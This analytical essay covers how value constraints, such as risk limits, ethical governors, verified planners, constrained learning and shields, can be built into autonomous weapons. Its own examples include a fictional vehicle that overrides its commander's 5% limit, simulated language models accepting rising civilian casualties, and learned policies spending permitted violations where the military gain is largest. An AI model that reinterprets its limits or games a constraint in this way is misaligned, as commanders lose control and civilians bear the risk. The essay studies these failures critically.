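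Engineers sometimes use weights to imitate a strict ranking. Nallur describes a small humanoid robot that the roboticists Vanderelst and Winfield programmed with Asimov's three laws. Every few seconds, its software predicted the results of the planned action and gave a penalty to any result that broke a law. The penalty was largest for the First Law and smallest for the Third, which tells a robot to protect itself. Nallur calls the design extremely fragile, because one typing error in the numbers could reverse the robot's priorities. Even with the correct numbers, weights only approximate a strict ranking. If the penalty is 1,000 points for injuring a person and 1 point for damage to the robot, the software will choose a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring someone over certain damage to the robot, because the expected penalty for the injury is only half a point.

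Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* why making the penalty infinite does not help. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss. Suppose a doctor can save a dying patient with any of three drugs, whose chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and minute. With an infinite penalty for death, all three are equally bad, and the doctor may pick any of them. Smith and the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach instead give each outcome two scores, one for lives and one for everything else. They average each score separately over the possible outcomes, and consider the second only if the actions tie on the first. The drugs then score −0.2, −0.01 and almost zero for lives, so the doctor must choose the safest.

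This is the lexical rule in the table. One drawback is that expected deaths almost never tie exactly, so the second score almost never matters. In Smith's example, the rule would forbid driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, because every drive has some tiny chance of killing someone.

### A radar track that may be an airliner

An invented case shows how much the four forms differ. An air defence system protects a site with 40 people and detects an object heading towards it. With probability *p* the object is a missile that will kill all of them. Otherwise it is an airliner with 150 people aboard. Firing stops a missile 90% of the time and always brings down an airliner.

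If the system fires, it saves 0.9 × 40 × *p* = 36*p* people on average and kills 150(1 − *p*). With a weight of *w* on deaths it causes, it should fire if

36*p* > 150*w*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 150*w* / (36 + 150*w*).

If all deaths count equally (*w* = 1), the system fires when *p* is above 0.806. If causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one (*w* = 10), it fires when *p* is above 0.977. A 1% limit on the chance of hitting an airliner requires *p* to be at least 0.99. Under an absolute ban the system never fires, because no sensor gives it complete certainty. Lexical priority gives the same threshold as *w* = 1, since lives are at stake on both sides and the rule compares the totals.

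Now suppose that the site holds only an unmanned radar. Holding fire would kill no one, and firing carries some risk to an airliner, so under lexical priority the system never fires, even if it puts the probability that the track is a missile at 99.9999%. There is good reason to count the people the radar will protect later, but doing so makes the decision depend on a guess about later attacks. A designer who uses a weight must instead say how many lives the radar is worth. If it is worth one life and *w* = 1, the system fires when the probability of a missile is above 0.994. The 1% limit requires a probability of 0.99, as it did when there were 40 people at the site.

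A risk limit stays the same whatever is at stake, which is both its attraction and its flaw. Suppose the missile threatens a town and would kill 4,000 people. A system with *w* = 10 fires whenever *p* is above 0.294, so it can fire at a track that is more likely to be an airliner than a missile. Someone who finds this monstrous has a reason to prefer the limit. But under the limit, the system lets the track continue towards the town even at *p* = 0.98, which is hard to defend to the people who live there.

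### Absolute rules under uncertainty

The idle air defence system seems to be a reason to doubt that anyone can follow the moral rules that many people regard as absolute. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised this problem with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people unless someone shoots the skier. If it is always wrong to kill someone who endangers others unintentionally, and nobody can tell whether this skier intends the harm, the question is how sure one must be of the intent before shooting.

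Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. If any chance of breaking the rule is too much, the rule forbids almost everything, since almost every act has some chance of breaking it. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it forbids almost nothing, and the air defence system could shoot at a probable airliner if enough people were at the site. The third answer is a threshold, such as the 1% limit. Most people would probably choose this, but risks that are each below a threshold can exceed it together. A shot at *p* = 0.995 has a 0.5% chance of hitting an airliner. If the errors are independent, two such shots have just under a 1% chance of hitting at least one, three have about 1.5%, and ten have 4.9%. Each shot is permissible whether or not the system fires the others, yet three or more together exceed the limit. Huemer's own example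 is the criminal courts. If juries convict on anything less than certainty, over enough trials they will almost certainly punish innocent people, even though each verdict was reasonable.

An obvious fix is to apply the limit to the whole series. Huemer objects that a court system would then have to demand more proof as the number of trials grew, or that a juror who had already convicted one doubtful defendant would need stronger evidence against the next. An air defence system that followed this rule would fire twice and then, having reached its limit, let the third missile through. The rule is still less absurd for weapons than for juries, because a commander could give a group of weapons a total allowance of risk for a night or a campaign and stop them for review when they had used it up. Weapons that shared an allowance would need a communications link to track its use, and jamming could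 break that link.

Another repair limits the risk to each individual and ignores the chance that somebody or other will die. Huemer tests this with a soldier in a just war who can end it in three ways, under a limit of 10%:

- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian;
- bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being civilians;
- let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, with its million inhabitants.

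The limit forbids only the first. Destroying one of the ten cities is certain to kill a million people, but each inhabitant of the ten has only a 10% chance of dying. A limit on the chance of hitting an airliner has a milder form of this defect, since it treats an aircraft with five people aboard like one with 500.

The doctrine of double effect offers another way to avoid the problem. An absolutist version of it forbids intentionally harming the innocent but sometimes permits harm as a foreseen, unintended side effect. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may be certain of not intending to kill the neighbours, so the uncertainty seems to disappear. Huemer replies that it returns whenever someone intentionally harms a person who may or may not be innocent. An air defence crew is in this position because it aims at the track itself. If the track is an airliner, the crew has deliberately shot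 at the people inside, having mistaken them for something else.

Martin Smith's solution keeps lexical priority but lets the agent ignore risks below a very low threshold. The driver may then go to the pharmacy, and the air defence system may protect an empty radar if the chance of an airliner is small enough. This solution also has a problem, because what the agent may ignore depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and the threshold is one in five million. Handing a friend a pill seems permissible, because the chance that it is poisoned is below the threshold. But if each pill is listed as a separate outcome, the chance of handing over any particular harmless pill is just as small, and ignoring all these outcomes leaves no basis for a decision. Smith's answer is to ignore outcomes because they are abnormal, not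 because they are improbable. The system could then perhaps ignore the risk of an airliner over a closed war zone but not on a scheduled route, even if the probabilities were equal. It would need a model of what is normal, and war tends to make such a model unreliable.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes "Filtered Maximization", the rule closest to an engineer's permitted set. Each outcome has a "duty value". The agent first discards every act whose expected duty value is too low, then chooses the act with the highest expected value among the rest. Because the filter uses an expected value, a designer can make it stricter when more people are at risk. A cap of 1.5 expected passenger deaths per shot equals the 1% limit for an airliner with 150 aboard, and a 0.5% limit for one with 300. But any cap on single shots still lets the risk accumulate over repeated shots.

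Huemer concludes that the absolutist should stop treating violations as infinitely important. If a certain violation counts against an act with weight *W*, which can be very large, then a violation with probability *p* counts with weight *pW*. The weight then rises gradually with the risk, but a sufficiently large benefit can justify anything. The argument shows that a lethal weapon could not fight under a rule of zero risk to civilians. It does not show that a risk limit is a bad rule for a machine, because engineers can choose a limit for practical reasons without believing that it marks the point where right becomes wrong.

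### One hundred tracks

The downside of caution is easier to see over many decisions. Suppose the air defence system meets 100 tracks, each either a missile heading for a different site with 40 people or an airliner carrying 150. It assigns a 0.5 probability of being a missile to 50 of the tracks, 0.9 to 20, 0.98 to another 20 and 0.995 to the remaining 10. On average, about 73 are missiles and 27 are airliners.

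| Rule | Tracks engaged | Airliners hit | Missiles not engaged | Passengers killed | People killed at the sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | 50 | 2.45 | 25 | 368 | 1,190 |
| *w* = 10 | 30 | 0.45 | 43 | 68 | 1,838 |
| 1% limit | 10 | 0.05 | 63 | 7.5 | 2,544 |
| Absolute ban | 0 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 2,902 |

All the figures except the tracks engaged are averages, and the last column includes the one missile in ten that gets past an interceptor. By design, the rule with *w* = 1 results in the fewest total deaths. But a system following it also shoots down two or three airliners, which no government could easily survive.

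Each step towards caution allows more additional deaths at the sites per passenger spared than the step before. Moving from *w* = 1 to *w* = 10 spares 300 passengers but allows 648 more deaths at the sites, about two for each passenger. Moving on to the 1% limit spares another 60 passengers and allows about 12 more deaths for each, and going from there to a ban allows about 48 more for each passenger spared. Someone who thinks that causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one should accept the first step and refuse the other two. The objector's claim that a constraint destroys the weapon's usefulness is true of the ban. Under the other three rules the weapon still makes its own decisions and stops some missiles, though under the 1% limit it stops only about nine of the 73.

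These results assume that the system's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that 98% of the tracks to which it gives a probability of 0.98 really are missiles. If the system is overconfident, and only 95% of the tracks it rates at 0.995 are missiles, then under the 1% limit it hits 0.5 airliners on average instead of 0.05, even though every shot complies with the rule according to the system's own probabilities. Strict limits depend on the most extreme probabilities, which are also the hardest to check. A tester needs hundreds of tracks of known identity to tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 2%, and few air defence crews ever see that many missiles.

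### Casualty limits in real targeting

For years the US military used its own numerical limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams defines it as the maximum number of possible noncombatant and civilian casualties that a decision-maker has the authority to accept for each strike on a target. A strike likely to kill more than a certain number of civilians could still go ahead if a more senior commander approved it, according to a former official quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

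Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that the limit came about after a missed strike. On 7 October 2001, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer forbade the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, and Omar got away. In this account, the limit was meant partly to make killing easier, because commanders wanted to be able to strike without arguing the case again whenever the expected deaths fell below a number fixed in advance.

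The number was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, but Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. A limit that rises with the importance of the target behaves much like a weight, since it trades civilian lives for military value at a rate someone has chosen. The limit was also flexible. When Gersten needed a value of 14 or 15 for a strike on Islamic State, he would ask Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, who by Gersten's account agreed "100 times out of 100". Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (April 2016) reported a general loosening of the rules.

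The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them effective or useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, disagreed, saying there was strong evidence that a lower value meant less harm to civilians. David Deptula, a retired general, thought the limit of zero had backfired by lengthening the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. They disagree partly about which deaths to count, since a cut-off value covers the people killed by strikes, while Deptula's objection concerns those who die because the strikes do not happen.

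Better records could have narrowed the dispute. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that nobody compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones, and that planners in 2003 had relied on old census figures. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul, setting off explosives that Islamic State had planted there and killing more than 100 civilians. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building, and the investigator found that the officer would have refused if he had known. No cut-off value could have prevented this, because the estimate it would have been applied to was wrong. An air defence system with badly calibrated probabilities fails in the same way.

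There is also no agreed number of acceptable civilian casualties for a designer to copy. Lattimer (2023) concludes from a strike on Jabalia, in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, that Israel's tolerance for civilian casualties was several times that of the United States in the war against Islamic State. American policy has also changed again since 2018. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 that called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

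A system still has a tolerance for civilian deaths when its designers don't set one. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, all since superseded, chose military actions for the countries involved, and scored the actions by a simulated number of civilian casualties. The average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Over whole simulations, it ranged from 17.6 for Gemini-2.5 to 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1. No one had chosen these levels of tolerance, but an army that used such a model for planning would in effect adopt its tolerance, including its tendency to accept more civilian deaths as a crisis went on.

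### How many errors an army may accept

A cut-off value limits the deaths that a commander expects when ordering a strike. Simpson and Müller consider deaths that nobody intends, when a weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant. They borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, where it means the degree of reliability that a system must meet. For example, a bridge may have to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a lighter load, the engineer or the inspector is to blame. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood carries the bridge away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

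For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. A strict level would allow no errors. Under a looser level, an army might permissibly use weapons that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and no one would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths. The level applies to a whole class of weapons over many uses rather than to each shot. In the example of the 100 tracks, 1.5% of shots hit airliners under *w* = 10, compared with 0.5% under the 1% limit, so a regulator who allowed one wrong target in 100 would reject the first rule and accept the second.

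The case for a strict level is that the enemy's civilians never agreed to the risk and seem to get nothing from it, while the army that owns the weapons keeps its soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller answer that the weapons should be compared with the armies that would otherwise fight. A dam in a valley that often floods exposes villagers to the new risk that it might burst, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. Simpson and Müller therefore require the risk to the other side's non-combatants to be both lower than the risk from an all-human force and as low as is technologically feasible.

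A policy can lower the total number of deaths and still fail the first condition. Simpson and Müller consider a population of 20 million in which each person has a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. Suppose a policy cuts the deaths to 11 by making almost everyone safer, but raises the risk to one million people fivefold. It is objectionable because those one million people cannot reasonably accept it. A policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest is unequal, but it is acceptable if no fairer policy is available. The rule with *w* = 1 minimises total deaths, but it could fail this test. If human crews facing the same 100 tracks would have hit only one airliner, the passengers are worse off with the machine, however many people it saves on the ground.

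Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to pass, most obviously where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in nearly uninhabited areas. They also think that a law making someone liable for every error might save lives by giving manufacturers a reason to improve, even if morality does not demand perfection. Their argument is persuasive if the war would happen anyway. But they concede that weapons which spare an army's own soldiers may make governments more willing to go to war. In that case, an all-human force fighting the same war is the wrong comparison, because without the weapons there might have been no war.

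Their first condition also requires knowing how often human forces kill civilians by mistake. If Garlasco is right that the Pentagon has not compared its predictions with the deaths that followed, even the most closely studied air force in the world cannot supply that figure. A manufacturer could then measure its weapon's error rate precisely and still not know whether the weapon was safer than the crew it replaced.

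## Where the constraint sits in the system

A designer who has chosen a rule, such as no strikes within 300 metres of an inhabited building, must also choose where in the system to put it. That choice determines how far the rule can be relied on and how much the weapon still decides. The radar-hunting munition from the earlier example could follow the 300-metre rule in four ways.

| Where the rule sits | How the munition follows it | What its makers can promise | What the munition still chooses |
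|---|---|---|---|
| Mission limits | Staff assign it an area with no buildings in or near it | No attack outside the area, if navigation works | Any target inside the area |
| A separate checking program | The program blocks attacks that break the rule | No attack that the program recognises as a violation | Which attacks to propose |
| The planner | It ranks the possible plans by how badly they break the rules | The best-ranked plan, if the descriptions of the plans are right | How to reach its goal when its usual plans fail |
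| Learned behaviour | Training penalises strikes near buildings | A low rate of violations in conditions like those of the training | Almost everything |

### Limits set before launch

An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attacks, so its user does not choose the exact target, moment or place. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) regard this as a core problem in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They recommend combining three kinds of control. Users can restrict the weapon by fixing its task, type of target, area, duration and effects, and by making sure they can deactivate it. They can control the surroundings by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away during the operation. They can also supervise the weapon and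 intervene.

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things the weapon encounters. Suppose that in every 10 square kilometres the weapon comes across one civilian object an hour that its sensors would mistake for a target. It would encounter an average of 12 such objects if it searched 40 square kilometres for three hours, but only one if it searched 10 square kilometres for one hour. The tighter limits reduce the expected number of mistakes by more than 90% with the same sensors.

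These limits on time and place are also the easiest to enforce, because the weapon needs only a clock and its position. A limit on the type of target is weaker, since a munition that may attack only radars must be able to recognise one. Keeping civilians out of an area depends on people on the ground, and on the civilians having somewhere else to go.

According to Boulanin and colleagues, the law requires users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them, and ethics may require more when the weapon targets people. Mission limits can provide that certainty over open sea but provide less over farmland, because they leave the weapon free to make any choice inside the permitted area, including a bad one. If the staff overlooked a farmhouse when they drew the area's boundary, the boundary does not protect the people in the house.

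In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders make many more of their decisions in advance. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would record commanders' decisions for a system that acts too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that they stop paying attention. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and other experts would first run the system in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds or speeding up an underwater vehicle that patrols for weeks.

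The directive would describe the system and the conditions it can handle, list the authorised missions and legal obligations, record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and state who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures, recovering damaged equipment and keeping records. In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the response that people had chosen for the matching scenario. The commander would receive the records once communications returned.

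The medical comparison supports deciding in advance, when there is time to think and ask for advice. It is less helpful on consent, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while commanders impose risks on other people. A doctor can also work out what a patient would have wanted in a situation the directive does not mention. Devitt expects directives for machines to spell out many more options and decision paths than orders to soldiers do, because soldiers can interpret an order and machines may not be able to. A directive with enough of these paths would be an over-detailed set of rules, and the objection would succeed against it. Devitt does not specify what a directive should prohibit, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for one to work.

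Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a demand for human control, which is close to the objector's complaint. They propose mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states a mission's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat machines in a similar way, though they accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that shared understanding and initiative apply only in part.

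Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. Its orders are to put concealment before speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not arrived, and starts the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

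Most people would want a human driver to do the same. But the example depends on how the 5% instruction is read. Read literally, it only told the vehicle to report a longer delay, which the vehicle tried to do. Hepworth and colleagues treat 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority, and describe the vehicle as relaxing its constraints to serve the commander's intent. If a machine may do that, nobody can know before the mission which actions it will treat as permitted. That matters little when the limit concerns travel time on an evacuation. But if an armed vehicle could ignore a ban on entering a village because it judged that the mission required entry, the ban would no longer be a value constraint. A designer who adopts mission command therefore has to specify which instructions the machine may reinterpret.

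### The ethical governor

Mission limits do not account for what the weapon finds once it arrives. The ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin designed in the 2000s, checks each lethal action just before the weapon carries it out. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that performs them, so engineers can add it without redesigning the rest of the robot. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within a safe range of speeds. In 2009, Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated a prototype they had built with US Army funding.

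The prototype stores each constraint as a record with several fields:

- **Type:** a prohibition or an obligation.
- **Origin:** the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
- **Status:** active or inactive for the current mission.
- **Description:** a short and a long version, which tell the operator why the governor allowed or blocked an attack.
- **Class:** for example military necessity or proportionality, which determines the order in which the governor applies the constraints.
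- **Logical form:** the condition that the software tests.

The governor keeps constraints from the laws of war in a long-term store and those from the rules of engagement in a short-term one, because the rules of engagement change from mission to mission. One prohibition, which protects cultural property, is written as a logical condition that is true when the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

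The robot's perception software labels each object, for instance as a combatant or noncombatant, and attaches a degree of certainty. Officers set a threshold for each label before the mission. The governor then converts the sensor data, the map and the mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". If the robot is authorized to use lethal force, the attack is militarily necessary and a person has accepted responsibility, the governor runs four checks.

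1. Is the system certain enough about the target? If not, it may not attack, but it can try to get a better look.
2. Does any active prohibition apply? A single one blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the system reclassifies it as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. Does at least one active obligation require the attack? If none does, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission.
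4. Can the robot attack with an acceptable amount of harm? If not, the governor blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports to the planning software and the operator which constraint was responsible, so that either can look for another course of action. The operator can also override the governor under a separate procedure.

The third check is unusual because it lets the robot fire only if its orders require the attack, even when nothing prohibits it. Once the robot has proposed an attack, it has no discretion over whether to fire, because the governor either blocks the attack or confirms that the robot must make it. The only thing left to decide is how to carry out an attack that the governor has confirmed.

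The fourth check determines how the system may attack. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would work. It discards positions that break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from each of the others, and keeps the least harmful. It then looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. The prototype's table has five levels of military necessity and allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. If the harm is too great, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

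Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that by default attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, the drone had orders to attack convoys and found one near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release position from which a 500-pound guided bomb would damage neither building, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

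The governor looks for the least harmful release position for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes, so it can miss a less harmful weapon. In the taxi example, the bomb passed, so the governor never evaluated the drone's four Hellfire missiles. The team's invented figures gave the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and each missile 20%, but the bomb could hurt noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away and a missile only up to 20 feet. Firing all four missiles would have had a 59% chance of success, if their chances were independent, and might have spared the taxi. A designer who wants to give more weight to civilians' lives could make the search start with the least destructive weapon. The search order and the table of acceptable harm are value judgements as much as the prohibition on hitting hospitals, though they look like technical details.

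The demonstration showed that software can apply rules of this kind consistently to the facts it receives, but not that a drone can obtain those facts. The 2009 report explicitly assumed that a robot could tell targets apart accurately in battle and measure its own certainty. In the simulation, the drone had correct information about which vehicles were the convoy and which was the taxi. Devitt describes how the assumption can fail. A sensor may report 95% confidence that an object is an enemy truck because it resembles the trucks in its training data, when the object is a set of cardboard wheels that the enemy has put there as a decoy. A 90% threshold does not prevent this error, because the governor checks only the sensor's reported confidence and cannot independently check whether the identification is correct.

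Nallur doubts the fourth check in particular, and wrote in 2020 that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge whether an attack is proportionate. The prototype avoids that inference by having people grade the target's importance in advance and then looking up the answer. This is reasonable if a target's importance stays the same during a mission. It fails if a minor convoy turns out to be carrying the enemy's last air defence missiles, or if the fighting has moved on and the convoy no longer matters.

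The governor also checks only lethal force. A drone that jammed a hospital's radios or drove refugees off a road would not trigger it. Arkin's wider architecture included other components to shape behaviour before it reached the governor, and the team expected a real system to use them.

It is unknown whether any army has adopted the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback from the Department of Defense. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reuse the convoy scenario as a test case in a newer project to score how ready a weapon is to act legally and ethically. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded that project.

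### Planners that rank their options

A governor that judges each option alone can block them all, leaving the robot without an action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, discuss a governor that predicts the likely results of the robot's options, compares them, and keeps the most ethical ones. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, build this comparison into the program that selects the plan.

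An earlier paper from the same group, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives the details of the method. It describes a program that flies an unmanned civilian aircraft. The program normally chooses from a library of plans that follow the rules of the air. If none of them works, it requests new ones from a route planner. The route planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the program picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares their next worst violations, and so on.

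In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. It has three options, and a higher number means a more serious concern.

| Plan | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), flying too low (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | Hitting people (5), flying too low (2) |
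| Land on an empty road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), flying too low (2) |

The program first rejects the field with people. The other two plans tie at 4, so it compares their next worst violations and chooses the road, which has a 2, over the power-line field, which has a 3. Arkin's governor would treat all of these concerns as prohibitions and reject every plan, which wouldn't help because the aircraft is about to come down anyway. The ranking always selects a plan if there is at least one, but it may select a wrong action because every alternative is worse.

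This ranking suits emergencies better than attacks, because an aircraft without fuel has to land somewhere, but a weapon can nearly always hold its fire. If a designer left "do not attack" off the list of plans, the program would choose the least bad attack. The ranking also ignores how likely a violation is and how many people it affects. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting one person counts the same as a certainty of hitting fifty, so the method has the same problem with small risks as lexical priority. Dennis and colleagues assume a civilian setting, and an air force would have to solve this problem before using their ranking in combat.

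The advantage of the method is that its makers can prove how the program will behave. They use model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a given statement holds in all of them. With three plans and four concerns, there are 4,096 ways to label which plan violates which concern, so a computer can try them all. In the earlier paper, Dennis and colleagues checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any time. They proved that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. Each proof took less than half a minute and covered 54 states of the program. The general result in the 2016 paper is that the program provably chooses the most ethical available plan, but only "to the best of its beliefs".

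The program's beliefs come from outside the proof. If camera data wrongly indicates that a field full of people is empty, the program chooses to land there, and the proof is still correct because this plan was the best of those described. In the early experiments, even the route planner was a stand-in, with its plans and labels written by hand for each scenario. Extending the proof to the camera would be far harder. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels can take 2<sup>10,000</sup> different forms, so a computer cannot try them all. Other methods can cover many images at once, but they need a precise definition of the property to be proved, which exists for "plan A violates a more serious concern than plan B" but not for "this image shows people in a field."

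The proof also does not show that the ranking or the principle is the right one. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how they discovered this with a smart home. They programmed it with the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one, and simulated a fire at night. The house could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. Getting people to safety scored 10 points, and having the lights on scored -1 for the electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, which made a slightly bad result the means to a good one. The doctrine therefore ruled out the lights, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

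Every rule in that program looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the program no longer treats having the lights on as bad in itself. A rescue vehicle with the same doctrine might refuse to break down a gate to reach a wounded soldier. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both that the program follows its principle and that it does the right thing in cases where people agree on the answer, such as a house on fire.

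Nallur objects that the 2016 method assumes a single context that the designers foresaw, which the group had conceded in its earlier paper. The program treats each phase of a flight as a separate context with its own ranking of concerns. If two contexts overlap, it may be unable to compare a concern from one with a concern from the other. A drone dodging a missile over a crowded market is in two contexts at once, and many such overlaps occur in war.

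Later research has widened what such proofs can express. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and model-check a prototype. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, their approach also allows for changing surroundings and several machines at once, and they tried it on an unmanned aircraft. These proofs still depend on a correct description of the world. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, warns that a formal certificate creates an expectation of safety that may be unjustified if the specification is incomplete.

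Dennis and colleagues state that their program is autonomous in choosing its actions but not in choosing its ethical concerns. It therefore has operational autonomy, since it finds its own course of action when its prepared plans fail, but not moral autonomy.

### Learning under a limit on average cost

A governor and a planner both need someone to write down the rules. Many newer systems learn how to behave by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. The software receives a reward *r* for each step that serves the mission and gradually adopts whatever behaviour earns the most. Its behaviour, called a policy and written π, specifies what it does in each situation. To add a constraint, engineers also give it a cost *c* whenever it does something it should not, and set a limit *d*:

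maximise E<sub>π</sub>[Σ *r*] while keeping E<sub>π</sub>[Σ *c*] ≤ *d*.

E<sub>π</sub> is the average over many missions under the policy, and Σ sums over the steps of one mission. The limit therefore applies to the average across missions, and a single mission can exceed it.

Suppose each strike within 300 metres of an inhabited building counts as one violation, and the limit *d* is 0.05, or one violation in 20 missions on average. In one mission out of ten, the munition finds the two radars from the earlier example, one worth 9 beside an apartment block and one worth 6 on an empty hillside. Breaking the rule there gains 3 points. If violations on other missions gain less, the highest-scoring policy within the limit attacks the radar beside the apartment block in half of these missions and commits no violations on the others. It averages 0.05 violations per mission, which is exactly the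 limit. Training under this constraint therefore produces a munition that uses its permitted violations where the military gain is largest.

An average can also hide the size of a single violation. An average limit of 0.1 civilian deaths per mission permits a policy that kills 100 people in one mission and nobody in the other 999.

The usual training method makes the limit even more like a price. Engineers have the software maximise

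E<sub>π</sub>[Σ *r*] − λ(E<sub>π</sub>[Σ *c*] − *d*),

and raise λ while the average cost is above *d* and lower it while the cost is below. The result is a weighted sum, with λ as the price of a violation. A designer who chooses *d* has chosen a weight without having to state it, and may never look at the value of λ that training arrives at.

Setting *d* to zero forbids all violations, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if every cost is zero. But engineers cannot confirm that a system meets this limit, because they can only estimate the average from simulated missions. If 3,000 simulated missions produce no violation, engineers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. Even this holds only if the war resembles the simulation, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make it differ.

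Learning under a limit is a poor way to enforce a rule that must hold every time, but it is still useful. It reduces violations overall and leaves the system a great deal of choice. The system can also learn to avoid situations in which it would have to choose between the rule and the mission, for example by approaching a town from the side where the radars are easier to reach.

### Shields

A shield is a program that monitors a learned policy and changes an action only when it would lead to a violation. It resembles Arkin's governor, but it usually covers all of a system's actions and checks for violations further into the future.

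Looking ahead matters because a system can lose the chance to obey a rule long before it breaks the rule. Suppose the munition flies at 50 metres per second, straight towards the edge of its area, and needs 400 metres to turn. A program that checks only the next second will let the munition fly on at 60 metres from the edge, since it will still be 10 metres inside one second later. By then, every possible manoeuvre crosses the boundary, because the munition had to start turning at least 400 metres from the edge.

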